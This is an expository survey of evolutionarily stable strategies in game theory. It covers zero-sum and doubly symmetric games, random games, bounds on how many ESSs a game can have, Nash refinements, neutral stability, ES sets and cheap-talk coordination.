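Ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with t = 0, is a symmetric zero-sum game, and no such game has a mixed ESS. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so u(y, x) = −u(x, y), and every strategy earns zero against itself. Suppose x were a mixed ESS and let i be an action in its support. Since x is an equilibrium, u(i, x) = u(x, x) = 0, and therefore u(x, i) = 0 as well. But the stability condition requires u(x, i) > u(i, i) = 0, a contradiction. An equilibrium mixture in a zero-sum game does not lose on average, but it gains nothing against mutants who play only actions in its support.

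The same argument applies to any mutant that ties with x, so an ESS of a symmetric zero-sum game has to be a strict equilibrium. This means it is a single action that beats every other action, so there can be at most one. Adding a constant to all the payoffs changes none of the comparisons, so the result also covers games in which the two payoffs always sum to the same amount. One example is Hawk-Dove when fighting does no harm (C = 0), where the payoffs always sum to V and Hawk is the ESS.

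The payoff matrix of a symmetric zero-sum game is antisymmetric (A' = −A), so z'Az is zero for every z. Any payoff matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, (A + A')/2, and an antisymmetric part, (A − A')/2. *On the computational complexity of evolution* (Avramopoulos, 2018) uses the fact that only the symmetric part affects a strategy's payoff against itself. The sign of z'Az, and therefore the stability condition, depends only on the symmetric part, but both parts determine which strategies are equilibria.

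### Games in which both players earn the same

In a doubly symmetric game, the payoff matrix is symmetric (A = A'), so both players receive the same payoff in every encounter. The standard example comes from population genetics, where the actions are alleles (variants of one gene) and a_ij is the survival chance of an animal that carries alleles i and j.

Let f(x) = x'Ax = u(x, x) be the average payoff in a population that plays x. In a doubly symmetric game, the ESSs are exactly the strict local maxima of f, the strategies whose average payoff exceeds that of every other nearby strategy. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) credits the result to Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund's 1988 book.

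The proof uses the resident's two leads from the definition, r = u(x, x) − u(y, x) against residents and m = u(x, y) − u(y, y) against mutants. Because u(x, y) = u(y, x), these two terms cancel when we add the leads, and

f(x) − f(y) = r + m.

If x is an ESS, then r is never negative, and local superiority makes m positive for every y close to x. So f(x) > f(y) for all such y, and x is a strict local maximum of f.

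For the converse, let x be a strict local maximum and y any other strategy. Moving a fraction ε of the way from x to y lowers the average payoff by

2εr + ε²(m − r),

which must be positive for every small ε. The first term dominates when ε is small, so r cannot be negative, and if r is zero, m must be positive. These are the two conditions that define an ESS.

A continuous function on the set of mixed strategies always has a maximum, so f has at least one. A doubly symmetric game lacks an ESS only when none of its local maxima is strict, meaning that each has other strategies arbitrarily close to it with the same average payoff. The simplest case is a game in which all payoffs are equal. Another has two duplicate actions, which earn 1 against themselves and each other, and a third action that always yields 0 to both players. Then f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)², which is highest for every mixture of the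 first two actions. Bomze, Schachinger and Ullrich (2016), in *The complexity of simple models*, note that every local maximum is strict for generic payoffs, that is, outside a thin set of special cases. Almost every doubly symmetric game therefore has an ESS. This is false of symmetric games in general, as rock-paper-scissors shows.

When A is not symmetric, an ESS need not maximise the average payoff even locally. In the Hawk-Dove game, the average payoff rises steadily as the population moves from the stable mixture towards all Dove. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, give a three-action example in which each action earns something against only one of the others (0.25, 0.30 and 0.35). The average payoff is about 0.098 at the mixed equilibrium and reaches 0.101 at a different mixture. This example contradicts their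 abstract, which states that an evolutionarily stable equilibrium is always a local maximum. The mixed equilibrium is evolutionarily stable because it passes the determinant check: after averaging, −D has 0.25 and 0.35 on its diagonal and a determinant of 0.065.

For any symmetric game, Avramopoulos rewrites local superiority as the condition that u(y, y) − u(x, y), as a function of y, has a strict local maximum at y = x. This does not reduce the search for an ESS to a single maximisation problem, because the function changes with the candidate x.

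### Games with random payoffs

Most games belong to none of these families. A typical game can be modelled by drawing each of the n² entries of the payoff matrix independently from the same continuous distribution. Exact ties then have probability zero, so every ESS is regular.

Haigh worked out how many pure ESSs a random game has. Action i is a pure ESS if its payoff against itself is the highest entry in column i, which happens with probability 1/n. The columns are independent, so the number of pure ESSs has a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability 1/n, whatever distribution the payoffs come from. The average is one, regardless of n. The probability of at least one pure ESS is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 75% with two actions and 70% with three, and falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as n grows. The remaining 25% of two-action games have a mixed ESS.

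For mixed ESSs the distribution matters, and specifically its upper tail, the probability that a payoff exceeds a large number. Hart and colleagues studied ESSs that use exactly two actions, and found two cases as n grows:

- If the tail shrinks exponentially or faster, as it does for uniform, normal and exponential payoffs, the probability that the game has a two-action ESS tends to 1.
- If the tail shrinks more slowly, as for Pareto, Cauchy and lognormal payoffs, the probability tends to 1 − 1/√e, about 39%. The probability of an ESS with one or two actions then tends to 1 − e^(−3/2), about 78%.

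The proof reduces the question to one about polygons. Given actions 1 and 2, each action k corresponds to a point in the plane whose coordinates are its payoffs against action 1 and action 2. Against a mixture that plays action 1 with probability p, action k earns p times its first coordinate plus (1 − p) times its second. Actions with equal payoffs lie on the same downward-sloping line, and actions with higher payoffs lie on higher parallel lines. So actions 1 and 2 are the best responses to some mixture of themselves exactly when the segment between their points is an edge on the upper right side of the convex hull, the smallest convex polygon containing all n points.

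Stability also requires that each action do better against the other than the other does against itself. In the picture, this means point 1 is the upper left end of the edge and point 2 is the lower right end. The payoffs are independent draws from one distribution, so the opposite arrangement is equally likely. The game has as many pairs of columns as one picture has pairs of points, so the expected number of two-action ESSs is half the expected number of upper right edges of a random polygon.

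With heavy tails, the point with the largest first coordinate lies far beyond all the others and usually has an unremarkable second coordinate. The reverse holds for the point with the largest second coordinate. All the other points fall below the line joining these two, so the polygon almost always has one upper right edge, and the expected number of two-action ESSs tends to ½. With thin tails, many points lie near the boundary and the number of edges grows without limit. In single draws of 10,000 points, the polygon had 29 corners for uniform coordinates and 4 for Cauchy ones.

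Events that concern separate pairs of columns are independent, and Hart and colleagues show that the dependence among overlapping pairs is weak enough for the number of two-action ESSs to approach a Poisson distribution. If its mean is μ, the probability that a game has no two-action ESS is therefore approximately e^(−μ), which is 1/√e for μ = ½ and tends to zero as μ grows.

For thin tails μ grows very slowly, in proportion to log n for uniform payoffs, √(log n) for normal ones and log log n for exponential ones. Even with a million actions, log log n is only about 2.6, so a limiting probability of 1 is a poor guide to games of ordinary size. If the payoff distribution is symmetric about its centre, the expected number of corners of the polygon is eight times μ. Three random points always form a triangle, so a random three-action game has on average one pure ESS and 3/8 of an ESS that uses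 two actions.

No one has proved how likely a large heavy-tailed game is to have an ESS of any size. Hart and colleagues conjecture that the total number of ESSs approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 11/6, which would make the chance about 84%. The mean is the sum of 1 for pure ESSs, ½ for two-action ones and ⅓ for three-action ones. ESSs with larger supports would disappear in the limit.

### How many actions a stable mixture uses

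Results for larger supports are mostly upper bounds. Pittel (2018) reports in *On Random Quadratic Forms* that Haigh proved, for one payoff distribution, that with probability approaching 1 no ESS uses more than 1.64n^(2/3) actions. Spyros Kontogiannis and Paul Spirakis extended the method to uniform and normal payoffs. According to Bomze and colleagues, Kontogiannis and Spirakis found that the probability of any ESS with n^(2/3) or more actions tends to zero, and that the expected number of ESSs grows no faster than e^(0.138n), or about 1.15ⁿ.

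The corresponding work on doubly symmetric games started in genetics, where the size of the support is the number of gene variants that can coexist. John Kingman assumed that the survival chances a_ij were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Every pair of actions in the support of an ESS must pass the two-action test, which in a doubly symmetric game means that a_ij is greater than the average of a_ii and a_jj. Kingman showed that a given set of r actions passes all its pair tests with probability at most 1/r!. There are at most nʳ/r! sets of r actions, so the expected number of sets that pass is at most

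nʳ/(r!)² ≤ (e²n/r²)ʳ.

If r is at least 3√n, the bracket is below 0.83 and the expression tends to zero as n grows. Kingman's constant was smaller, at 2.49, and Pittel lowered it to 2.14 for a broad class of payoff distributions.

A set can pass all the pair tests without being the support of an ESS, which limits this method. Pittel proved that, with high probability, some sets of up to about 2n^(1/3) actions pass, so the pair tests alone cannot push the bound below that. He conjectures that the true maximum is far smaller, at most some power of log n. As evidence, he shows that a set that passes the pair tests and does not contain the support of a smaller equilibrium of the same kind is very unlikely to have more than (2/3)log₂n actions.

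More is known about the ESS with the highest average payoff, the global maximum of f. In *On Sparsity of the Solution to a Random Quadratic Optimization Problem*, Chen and Pittel (2018) prove that for many payoff distributions, including the normal, the number of actions it uses is very likely at most a power of log n. They also cite an earlier result by Chen and Jiming Peng that this ESS almost always uses at most two actions if each a_ij is the average of two independent normal draws, one for each order of the players.

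*Optimization-Based Algorithm for Evolutionarily Stable Strategies against Pure Mutations* (2018) reports similar results from experiments on three classes of finite games: uniformly random games, games from GAMUT (a standard collection of test games), and a model of cancer. Games in all three classes typically had an ESS with a small support. The algorithm looks for strategies that need only resist pure mutants, which is a weaker requirement than full evolutionary stability.

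All the theorems assume that payoffs are statistically independent. Duong and Han (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices*, consider this too restrictive for real applications and list correlated payoffs as an open problem. Payoffs are likely to be correlated when two actions are similar, since both should earn similar amounts against the same opponent.

### The largest possible number of stable strategies

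Random games have few ESSs, but specially designed games can have very many. By the Bishop-Cannings theorem, the support of one ESS cannot equal or lie inside the support of another. The number of ESSs in a game therefore cannot exceed the size of the largest family of sets of actions in which no set contains another. By Sperner's theorem, that size is the number of ways to choose half of the n actions (rounded down if n is odd), or about 2ⁿ/(1.25√n).

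To prove the bound, put the n actions in random order. If an ESS uses k actions, the probability that they fill the first k places is one divided by the number of ways to choose k actions from n. This cannot happen for two different ESSs in the same ordering, because one support would then contain the other, which is impossible for ESSs. The probabilities for all the ESSs therefore sum to at most 1. Each probability is smallest when k is half of n, rounded down if n is odd, so there are at most as many ESSs as there are ways to choose that many actions from n.

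The Stag Hunt reaches the limit of two for two actions, and rock-paper-scissors with t > 1 reaches the limit of three for three. For four actions the limit is six, and the only family of that size consists of all six pairs. No game has such a family, because three actions cannot form three stable pairs. To see this, subtract a constant from each column so that every action earns zero against itself, which leaves all comparisons unchanged. If actions 1 and 2 form a stable pair, the mixture must earn at least as much as action 3 does against it. Written out, this is

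a₁₂a₂₁ ≥ a₁₂a₃₁ + a₂₁a₃₂.

If actions 2 and 3 also form a stable pair, a₃₂ is positive, so a₂₁ > a₃₁, which means action 2 is a better reply to action 1 than action 3 is. If actions 1 and 3 form a stable pair too, the same reasoning gives a₃₁ > a₂₁, a contradiction. So the limit cannot always be reached.

The best lower bounds come from doubly symmetric games, in which we can count ESSs as local maxima. One method is to join smaller games together. Take several doubly symmetric games as blocks, and let two players who choose actions from different blocks each earn t, a number larger than any strategy's payoff against itself within a block. Suppose that a population plays block i with probability α_i and that play within that block earns v_i against itself. The average payoff is

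t − Σ(t − v_i)α_i².

Because every t − v_i is positive, the average payoff is highest when the population uses all the blocks, with α_i proportional to 1/(t − v_i), and raising any v_i raises that payoff. The strict local maxima of the whole game are therefore exactly the combinations of one strict local maximum from each block, so the number of ESSs in the whole game is the product of the numbers in the blocks.

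Bomze and colleagues illustrate this with t = 2, a block of three actions and a block of two.

| Payoff to both players | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Action 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Action 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first block has two ESSs. Each plays action 3 two fifths of the time and either action 1 or action 2 the other three fifths. The second block also has two, since each of its actions is stable alone. The full game therefore has 2 × 2 = 4 ESSs, each using three actions. One of them plays actions 1, 3 and 4 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Against it, these three actions each earn 11/6, while action 2 earns 4/3 and action 5 earns 5/3.

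Because the numbers multiply, k copies of a block with n actions and N ESSs have Nᵏ ESSs among kn actions, so the number grows by a factor of N^(1/n) for each action added. If each action in a block earns 1 against itself and 0 against the others, blocks of three actions give a factor of 3^(1/3), or 1.4422, and blocks of two or four give 1.4142. Broom, Cannings and Vickers later raised the factor to 1.4592, and Bomze and colleagues raised it to 1.4933 with a game of 24 actions that has 15,120 ESSs. Sperner's limit for 24 actions is 2,704,156.

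Good blocks are rare, so random sampling would hardly ever find them. Bomze and colleagues search among cyclically symmetric matrices, in which the actions are arranged on a circle and the payoff depends only on the distance between them. Rotating the circle by one place leaves the game unchanged, so rotating an ESS also gives an ESS, and finding one in a game with n actions usually yields n of them. In one of their games with nine actions, an action earns 0 against itself, 35 against its neighbours, 12 at distance two and 20 at distances three and four. This game has 27 ESSs, each using five actions.

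They also enlarge a game by replacing an action with two near-copies, each of which does slightly better against itself than against the other. An ESS that used the original action then becomes two ESSs, one using each copy. Doing this to three suitably placed actions of the nine-action game gives a 12-action game with 104 ESSs, a rate of about 1.473. *Constructing Patterns of (Many) ESSs Under Support Size Control* (Bomze and Schachinger, 2019) studies how to build games with many ESSs while controlling how many actions each one uses.

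Joining games also shows that, in doubly symmetric games, the average factor by which the largest possible number of ESSs grows per action converges to a limit as the number of actions increases. This limit is at least 1.4933 and, by Sperner's theorem, at most 2, but its exact value is unknown. Bomze and colleagues leave open whether the number of ESSs that share the highest average payoff can grow equally fast. That number can grow by a factor of at least 1.4422 per action, because the ESSs produced by joining three-action blocks all have the same average payoff.

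## How evolutionary stability compares with other refinements of Nash equilibrium

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but some have no ESS, because an ESS must also meet a stability condition. This is one of many conditions, called equilibrium refinements, that game theorists have added to Nash equilibrium to keep some equilibria and discard others. Most refinements were developed for rational players rather than evolving populations, yet every ESS satisfies two of the best known.

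### Why game theorists refine Nash equilibrium

A theory that tells rational players how to act should not give any of them a reason to act differently once they all know it. As van Damme explains in *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), the theory must therefore recommend a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria depend on threats that no rational player would carry out. *The Limits of ESS Methodology* (Huttegger and Zollman, 2010) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a market that a chain store dominates. In one equilibrium, the firm stays out because the store would fight it. The store loses nothing by planning to fight, because the firm never enters, but if the firm did enter, the store would earn more by sharing the market.

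A symmetric game with two actions can have the same defect.

| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 0 |
| Action B | 0 | 0 |

B is a best response to itself, so both players choosing B is an equilibrium. But A weakly dominates B, meaning that A never earns less than B and earns more against some opponents. B is a best response only if the opponent never plays A.

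Five refinements matter most for the comparison with ESSs:

- An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each player's strategy is also a best response to a sequence of opponents' strategies that play every action with positive probability and approach the equilibrium. Reinhard Selten introduced it in 1975 to discard equilibria that make sense only if nobody ever makes a mistake.
- An equilibrium is proper if such a sequence exists in which any action that earns less than another is also far less likely, with the ratio of their probabilities tending to zero. Roger Myerson proposed this in 1978 because players should try harder to avoid costly mistakes.
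- An equilibrium is quasi-strict if the players give positive probability to all their best responses. John Harsanyi's aim was to avoid equilibria in which an unused action does just as well as the ones in use.
- An equilibrium is regular in Harsanyi's sense if the equations that define it have an invertible matrix of derivatives there. The equilibrium then shifts smoothly when payoffs change slightly, so the prediction does not depend on exact payoffs.
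- A set of equilibria is strategically stable if, whatever mistakes the players make, the game with sufficiently rare mistakes has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller closed set has this property. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced it in 1986 because perfection requires only that some pattern of mistakes support the equilibrium. They used sets because, as van Damme notes in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (1991), several desirable properties are incompatible with a single prescribed strategy for every contingency.

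Selten's condition rules out B in the game above because A is the better choice if there is any chance that the opponent plays A. If a useless third action is added to the game, B satisfies the condition again.

| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Action B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action C | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Suppose that the opponent intends to play B but by mistake plays A with probability a and C with probability c. Then A earns a − 2c and B earns 0, so B is a best response whenever a is at most 2c. B is therefore perfect, although nobody has any reason to play C. B is not proper, because against B, C earns 3 less than B while A earns the same as B. Properness therefore requires c to become vanishingly small relative to a, and A then earns more than B.

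### What every ESS satisfies

Huttegger and Zollman point out that evolutionary stability has the same structure as these refinements. In each case one starts at an equilibrium, disturbs it and checks whether it survives. In Selten's refinement the disturbance is a player's mistake, and in Maynard Smith and Price's evolutionary stability it is a small group of mutants.

No ESS is weakly dominated. If a strategy y weakly dominates a symmetric equilibrium strategy x, then y earns at least as much against x as x does. Since x is a best response to itself, the two earn the same, so stability requires u(x, y) > u(y, y). But y earns at least as much as x against every strategy, including y, so x is not an ESS. Van Damme reports that the perfect equilibria of a two-player game are exactly the undominated ones, so (x, x) is a perfect equilibrium whenever x is an ESS.

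Van Damme (1987) proved the stronger result that every ESS x gives a proper equilibrium (x, x). It follows from local superiority, which means that x earns more against every other nearby strategy than that strategy earns against itself. One proof constructs a sequence of strategies that converges to x and in which mistakes that lose more payoff are much less likely.

1. Pick a small number η. Assign probabilities proportional to 1, η, η² and so on to the actions, in every possible order, and let P be the set of all mixtures of the resulting strategies. A best response chosen from P gives each action at most η times the probability of any action that earns more.
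2. Let U be a closed and convex neighbourhood of x in which x is locally superior. The fixed-point argument behind Nash's theorem works for any closed, bounded and convex set of strategies, so some strategy y in both P and U is a best response to itself among the strategies in both sets.
3. As η tends to zero, P grows to cover all mixed strategies. Any limit of the strategies y is therefore a best response to itself within U, and so earns at least as much against itself as x earns against it. By local superiority, the only such strategy is x.
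4. So y approaches x and eventually lies inside U, not on its boundary. Payoffs are linear, so if some strategy in P did better against y, a short step from y towards it would also do better and would stay within U. Hence y is a best response to itself in the whole of P, and the sequence satisfies Myerson's condition.

The same argument works if we replace P with any other set that restricts both players in the same way and grows to cover all mixed strategies. An ESS therefore survives every pattern of rare mistakes that the two players share, not only the one in Myerson's definition.

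Local superiority also implies that an ESS x is isolated from other symmetric equilibria. Any other strategy y near x earns less against itself than x earns against y, so y is not a best response to itself.

None of these implications holds in reverse. The mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt satisfies all five refinements but is not an ESS. It plays both actions, so it is automatically quasi-strict and proper. It is isolated, since the game has only three symmetric equilibria. It is also regular, and regular equilibria survive all small trembles, so on its own it forms a strategically stable set. But mutants who always hunt stag can invade. Trembles are used to check whether a player would still be willing to use the equilibrium strategy after small mistakes, not whether a group that departs from it in the same direction would gain.

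An ESS need not be quasi-strict. In the Abakuks example, action 1 is an ESS, but two unused actions are also best replies to it. Etessami and Lochbihler note that an ESS of a symmetric two-player game is regular exactly when it is quasi-strict. Regular ESSs are also regular in Harsanyi's sense, because D is negative definite, which makes the matrix of derivatives nonsingular.

Action 1 in the Abakuks example shows what can happen without regularity. If the payoff of actions 2 and 3 against action 1 rises from 1 to 1.1, action 1 is no longer an equilibrium, and three new equilibria appear near it. One plays actions 1 and 2 with probabilities 10/11 and 1/11, another plays actions 1 and 3 with the same probabilities, and the third uses all three actions. The first two are ESSs and replace the original one, so a small error in measuring the payoffs would change how many stable strategies the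 game appears to have.

| Refinement | Exists in every finite two-player game? | Does every ESS satisfy it? | Is every symmetric equilibrium that satisfies it an ESS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | No (Hawk-Dove) | Yes |
| Quasi-strict | Yes | No (Abakuks example) | No (Stag Hunt mixture) |
| Regular (Harsanyi) | No, but in almost every game | No (Abakuks example) | No (Stag Hunt mixture) |
| Proper | Yes | Yes | No (Stag Hunt mixture) |
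| Perfect | Yes | Yes | No (Stag Hunt mixture) |

### Is it a defect that some games have no ESS?

Perfect and proper equilibria exist in every finite game. Without U, the proof above gives a symmetric proper equilibrium for any symmetric game, because the strategies that are best responses to themselves within P always have a limit as η tends to zero. *Perfection and Stability of Stationary Points with Applications in Noncooperative Games* (2002) obtains the same result and contrasts it with evolutionary refinements that may fail to exist.

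Some theorists conclude that evolutionary stability is too strict. Some games have no ESS, so the concept is incomplete for anyone who wants a theory that advises players in every game. Bomze and Weibull (1995), in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?*, observe that many games of interest to economists have no ESS, only strategies that meet a weaker requirement. Huttegger and Zollman object to the way the concept is used rather than to its definition. They criticise what they call ESS methodology, the habit of modelling a situation as a game, finding its ESSs and treating these as the possible outcomes of evolution. They argue that populations can also settle in states that are not ESSs, even in games without unusual payoffs.

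The opposite view is that the absence of an ESS is information about the game. In his 1991 survey, van Damme leaves evolutionary stability aside because it is "motivated completely differently" from the other refinements. It describes the result of natural selection rather than reasoning, and selection need not have a resting point. In rock-paper-scissors with a tie payoff t between 0 and 1, for instance, it would be wrong to call the equal mixture stable, because every mutant can invade it.

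Which view is right depends on why the game has no ESS. In rock-paper-scissors with t strictly between 0 and 1, small changes to the payoffs do not create one. Other games have no ESS because of a tie that seems to have no practical meaning. Conitzer proves that if two actions are duplicates, neither can be in the support of any ESS. Listing one action under two names can therefore remove an ESS, although nobody behaves differently. The complaint that the concept is too strict is much stronger for these games.

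### Neutral stability

The simplest way to weaken evolutionary stability is to allow ties. Under Maynard Smith's 1982 definition, x is neutrally stable if it is a best response to itself and u(x, y) ≥ u(y, y) for every other best response y to x. A mutant that ties with the residents can then persist, but it cannot do better than them while it is rare.

Neutral stability accommodates duplicate strategies and ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where t = 0 and the equal mixture ties with every mutant. But a neutrally stable strategy need not exist either. When t is strictly between 0 and 1, the equal mixture is the only equilibrium and every mutant beats it, so no strategy is neutrally stable. Weibull's (2012) lecture *Evolutionary Game Theory* uses this game as an example.

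| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This game is rock-paper-scissors with t = 1 on a different payoff scale, so each action can be invaded by the other action that earns the same payoff against it. The equal mixture earns 2/3 against every strategy, while each action earns 1 against itself, so any action can invade the mixture. The three actions and the equal mixture are the only symmetric equilibria, so the game has no neutrally stable strategy.

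Neutral stability, which allows ties, also does not imply perfection, whereas evolutionary stability does. Suppose actions 1 and 2 each earn 1 against either of them. Against action 3, action 1 earns 0 and action 2 earns 1. Action 3 always earns 0. Action 1 is neutrally stable, because only mixtures of actions 1 and 2 do as well against action 1 as it does against itself, and all of these earn 1 against each other. But action 2 weakly dominates action 1, so action 1 is not perfect.

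The main weakness of neutral stability is that a neutrally stable strategy need not be isolated. Neutral mutants face no selection, so chance can change the population until the original strategy is no longer common.

### Evolutionarily stable sets

Bernhard Thomas proposed in 1985 testing a whole set of strategies for stability. A closed, non-empty set X of symmetric equilibrium strategies is an evolutionarily stable set, or ES set, if each x in X has a neighbourhood in which u(x, y) ≥ u(y, y) for every y, with strict inequality whenever y is outside X. The population may drift within the set, but selection acts against any nearby strategy outside it.

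A single strategy forms an ES set exactly when it is an ESS, because the definition then reduces to local superiority. ES sets are useful when a game has duplicate actions. The earlier game has two duplicate actions, which earn 1 against themselves and each other, and a third action that always yields 0. It has no ESS, but the mixtures of the two duplicates form an ES set. If a mutant y plays the third action with probability q, every strategy in the set earns 1 − q against y, while y earns only (1 − q)² against itself. When all payoffs in a game are equal, the set of all strategies is an ES set.

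Every member of an ES set is neutrally stable, so a game with no neutrally stable strategy has no ES set. But a game can have a neutrally stable strategy and still have no ES set. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is the equal mixture, which is neutrally stable but ties with every mutant. An ES set allows ties only with mutants that are themselves equilibria, and here none are, so the equal mixture does not form an ES set.

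Balkenborg and Schlag (2001) proved in *Evolutionarily stable sets* that a game has only finitely many ES sets and that, in two-player games, these sets are more uniformly robust than their definition suggests. Their paper *On the Interpretation of Evolutionary Stable Sets* describes this robustness. If a population plays any strategy in the set and a small enough mutation occurs, no mutant spreads, and selection drives out any mutant from outside the set. The same size limit applies to every mutant and every resident strategy, so the whole set shares one invasion barrier, as a single ESS does.

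A strategy is robust against indirect invasions if no series of neutral replacements can lead to a population that some mutant can then invade. Narang and Shaiju proved that, in games with distinct player roles and a continuous range of choices, the strategies reachable from a robust one through neutral replacements form a minimal ES set. For games with distinct roles and finitely many actions, Balkenborg and Schlag developed a counterpart to ES sets called strict equilibrium sets.

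### Equilibrium entrants

An ESS has to resist every mutant. *Evolutionary Stability with Equilibrium Entrants* (Swinkels, 1992) argues that this is too strict, because the mutants that upset a strategy may be very unstable or may differ from it only in irrelevant ways. Swinkels therefore considers only entrants who are satisfied with their entry. A strategy x is robust against equilibrium entrants if there is a threshold such that, whenever the share ε of entrants is below it, no other strategy y is a best response to the resulting population, (1 − ε)x + εy.

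In a version of an example from Weibull's lecture, two players may enter a prisoner's dilemma, but either can veto it, in which case both get a payoff of 2.

| Payoff to the row player | Opponent abstains | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperate | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Abstaining is the only symmetric equilibrium. Defecting earns more than cooperating against an opponent who sometimes enters, so no symmetric equilibrium includes cooperation. If nobody cooperates, defecting against an opponent who sometimes defects earns less than the 2 from abstaining, so no symmetric equilibrium includes defection either. But abstaining is not even neutrally stable, because cooperators and abstainers both earn 2 against abstainers, while against cooperators, cooperators earn 4 and abstainers earn only 2.

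Cooperators are not equilibrium entrants, because each would do better by defecting when the others cooperate. Every strategy earns 2 against an abstainer, so a group can be equilibrium entrants only if its strategy is a best response to itself. Abstaining is the only strategy that is a best response to itself, so it is robust against equilibrium entrants.

By the same reasoning, an equilibrium that plays every action is robust against equilibrium entrants if it is the game's only symmetric equilibrium. This includes the equal mixture in rock-paper-scissors for t between 0 and 1. Ruling out unsatisfied entrants makes sense for people who choose deliberately and can foresee what others will do. It is less convincing for animals, because a mutation need not be a good response to the population in which it arises. For example, cooperating mutants would spread among abstainers until defectors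 appeared.

A strategy that is robust against equilibrium entrants may not exist. If all payoffs are equal, every strategy is a best response to everything, so any entrant is satisfied and no strategy is robust. Swinkels therefore defined an equilibrium evolutionarily stable (EES) set, a smallest closed set of equilibria that small groups of satisfied entrants cannot take the population out of. In the game with equal payoffs, this set contains every strategy. In Weibull's full version of the entry game, players who abstain also have a plan for what they would have done after entering. Abstaining strategies that differ only in this plan are duplicates. Weibull notes that abstaining is compatible with an EES set, although mutants who enter and cooperate can invade a population that abstains.

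Even EES sets may not exist. In rock-paper-scissors with t = 1, a few players who always choose paper are satisfied in a population that always chooses rock, and a few who always choose rock are satisfied in a population that plays the equal mixture. In both cases the resulting population is not an equilibrium, so no set of equilibria can contain it.

None of the following games has an ESS, and the weaker concepts differ on which strategies they accept.

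| Game | Neutrally stable | ES set | Robust against equilibrium entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, t = 0 | Equal mixture | None | Equal mixture |
| Rock-paper-scissors, t between 0 and 1 | None | None | Equal mixture |
| Rock-paper-scissors, t = 1 | None | None | None |
| Two duplicate actions and a worse third | Every mixture of the duplicates | All mixtures of the duplicates | The set of these mixtures, but no single strategy |
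| Entry game | None | None | Abstain |

EES sets are also related to the refinements for rational players. According to Swinkels, they survive the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies, and in almost all two-player games with several stages they produce payoffs consistent with proper equilibria. *Evolution and Strategic Stability* (Swinkels, 1992), a companion paper, gives an evolutionary condition under which a set of strategies contains a strategically stable set. Balkenborg and Schlag showed that in two-player games ES sets are also EES sets.

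### Talking before the game

Pre-play communication separates these concepts more clearly, because strategies can drift when some messages go unsent. In *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap-Talk Coordination Games*, Banerjee and Weibull (2000) study a game in which two players simultaneously send messages from a fixed list at no cost, see both messages, and then choose actions. Suppose the actions are Good and Bad. The players earn 2 each if both choose Good, 1 each if both choose Bad, and 0 if their actions differ. Without messages, both pure strategies are ESSs.

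With two or more messages, no strategy is an ESS. A full strategy specifies what to do after every pair of messages, including pairs that contain a message its player never sends. Changing the plan for those pairs never affects payoffs, so every strategy has duplicates. This problem disappears if a strategy specifies only which message to send and how to respond to each message from the opponent. But plans for responding to a message that nobody sends still have no effect on payoffs, and drift in those plans can matter.

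With two messages, 1 and 2, mutants can invade a population that always sends message 1 and then plays Bad, if residents would also play Bad in response to message 2. The mutants send message 2 as a secret handshake, playing Bad against message 1 and Good against message 2. They therefore earn 1 against residents and 2 against each other.

Residents can prevent this by punishing message 2. If they respond to it by playing Good with probability 1/3, a mutant who sends it earns at most 2/3 against them. The population then does better than any mutant that sends message 2, and mutants that send message 1 can at best tie with it. So the residents' strategy is neutrally stable, even though everyone earns only 1.

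Nobody ever sends message 2, however, so punishing it brings no benefit. Mutants who would respond to it with Good earn exactly the same as the residents, and their share can rise by chance. If their share is s, a newcomer who sends message 2 and always plays Good earns

(1 − s) × 2/3 + s × 2 = 2/3 + 4s/3.

This exceeds 1 when s is above 1/4, so the newcomers then earn more than the residents and can spread. They earn 2 when they meet each other.

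An ES set cannot contain the punishing strategy, because it would also have to contain every population along the path of neutral drift, including some that are not equilibria because message 2 has become the better choice. Considering only satisfied entrants does not make the strategy stable either. The mutants who would respond with Good are satisfied because they earn as much as anyone, and so are the newcomers who send message 2 once it is the better choice. The cooperators in the entry game were not satisfied, because they would have done better by defecting, whereas two players who both choose Good have no reason to change.

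Neutral stability allows only a short list of payoffs in this game. Banerjee and Weibull prove that with n messages they are 1, 1½, 1⅔ and so on up to 2 − 1/n, together with 2. The intermediate payoffs come from groups of messages that are "polite" to each other. With two messages, each player sends either one half the time, and the players choose Good if their messages differ and Bad if they match, for an average of 1½. A mutant gains nothing by playing Good when the messages match, since the resident plays Bad. If a mutant sends message 1 with probability p and otherwise copies the residents, two such mutants earn

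2 − p² − (1 − p)²

on average against each other. This is highest at p = ½, so mutants who favour one message do worse against each other than residents do against them.

Only some of these payoffs survive drift. Karl Schlag had already shown that, after removing duplicate plans, the only ESS is the polite strategy that uses every message, which earns 2 − 1/n. He also found that the payoff of 2 arises in an ES set. A polite group that leaves some message unused is neutrally stable but can break down in the same way as the punishing strategy.

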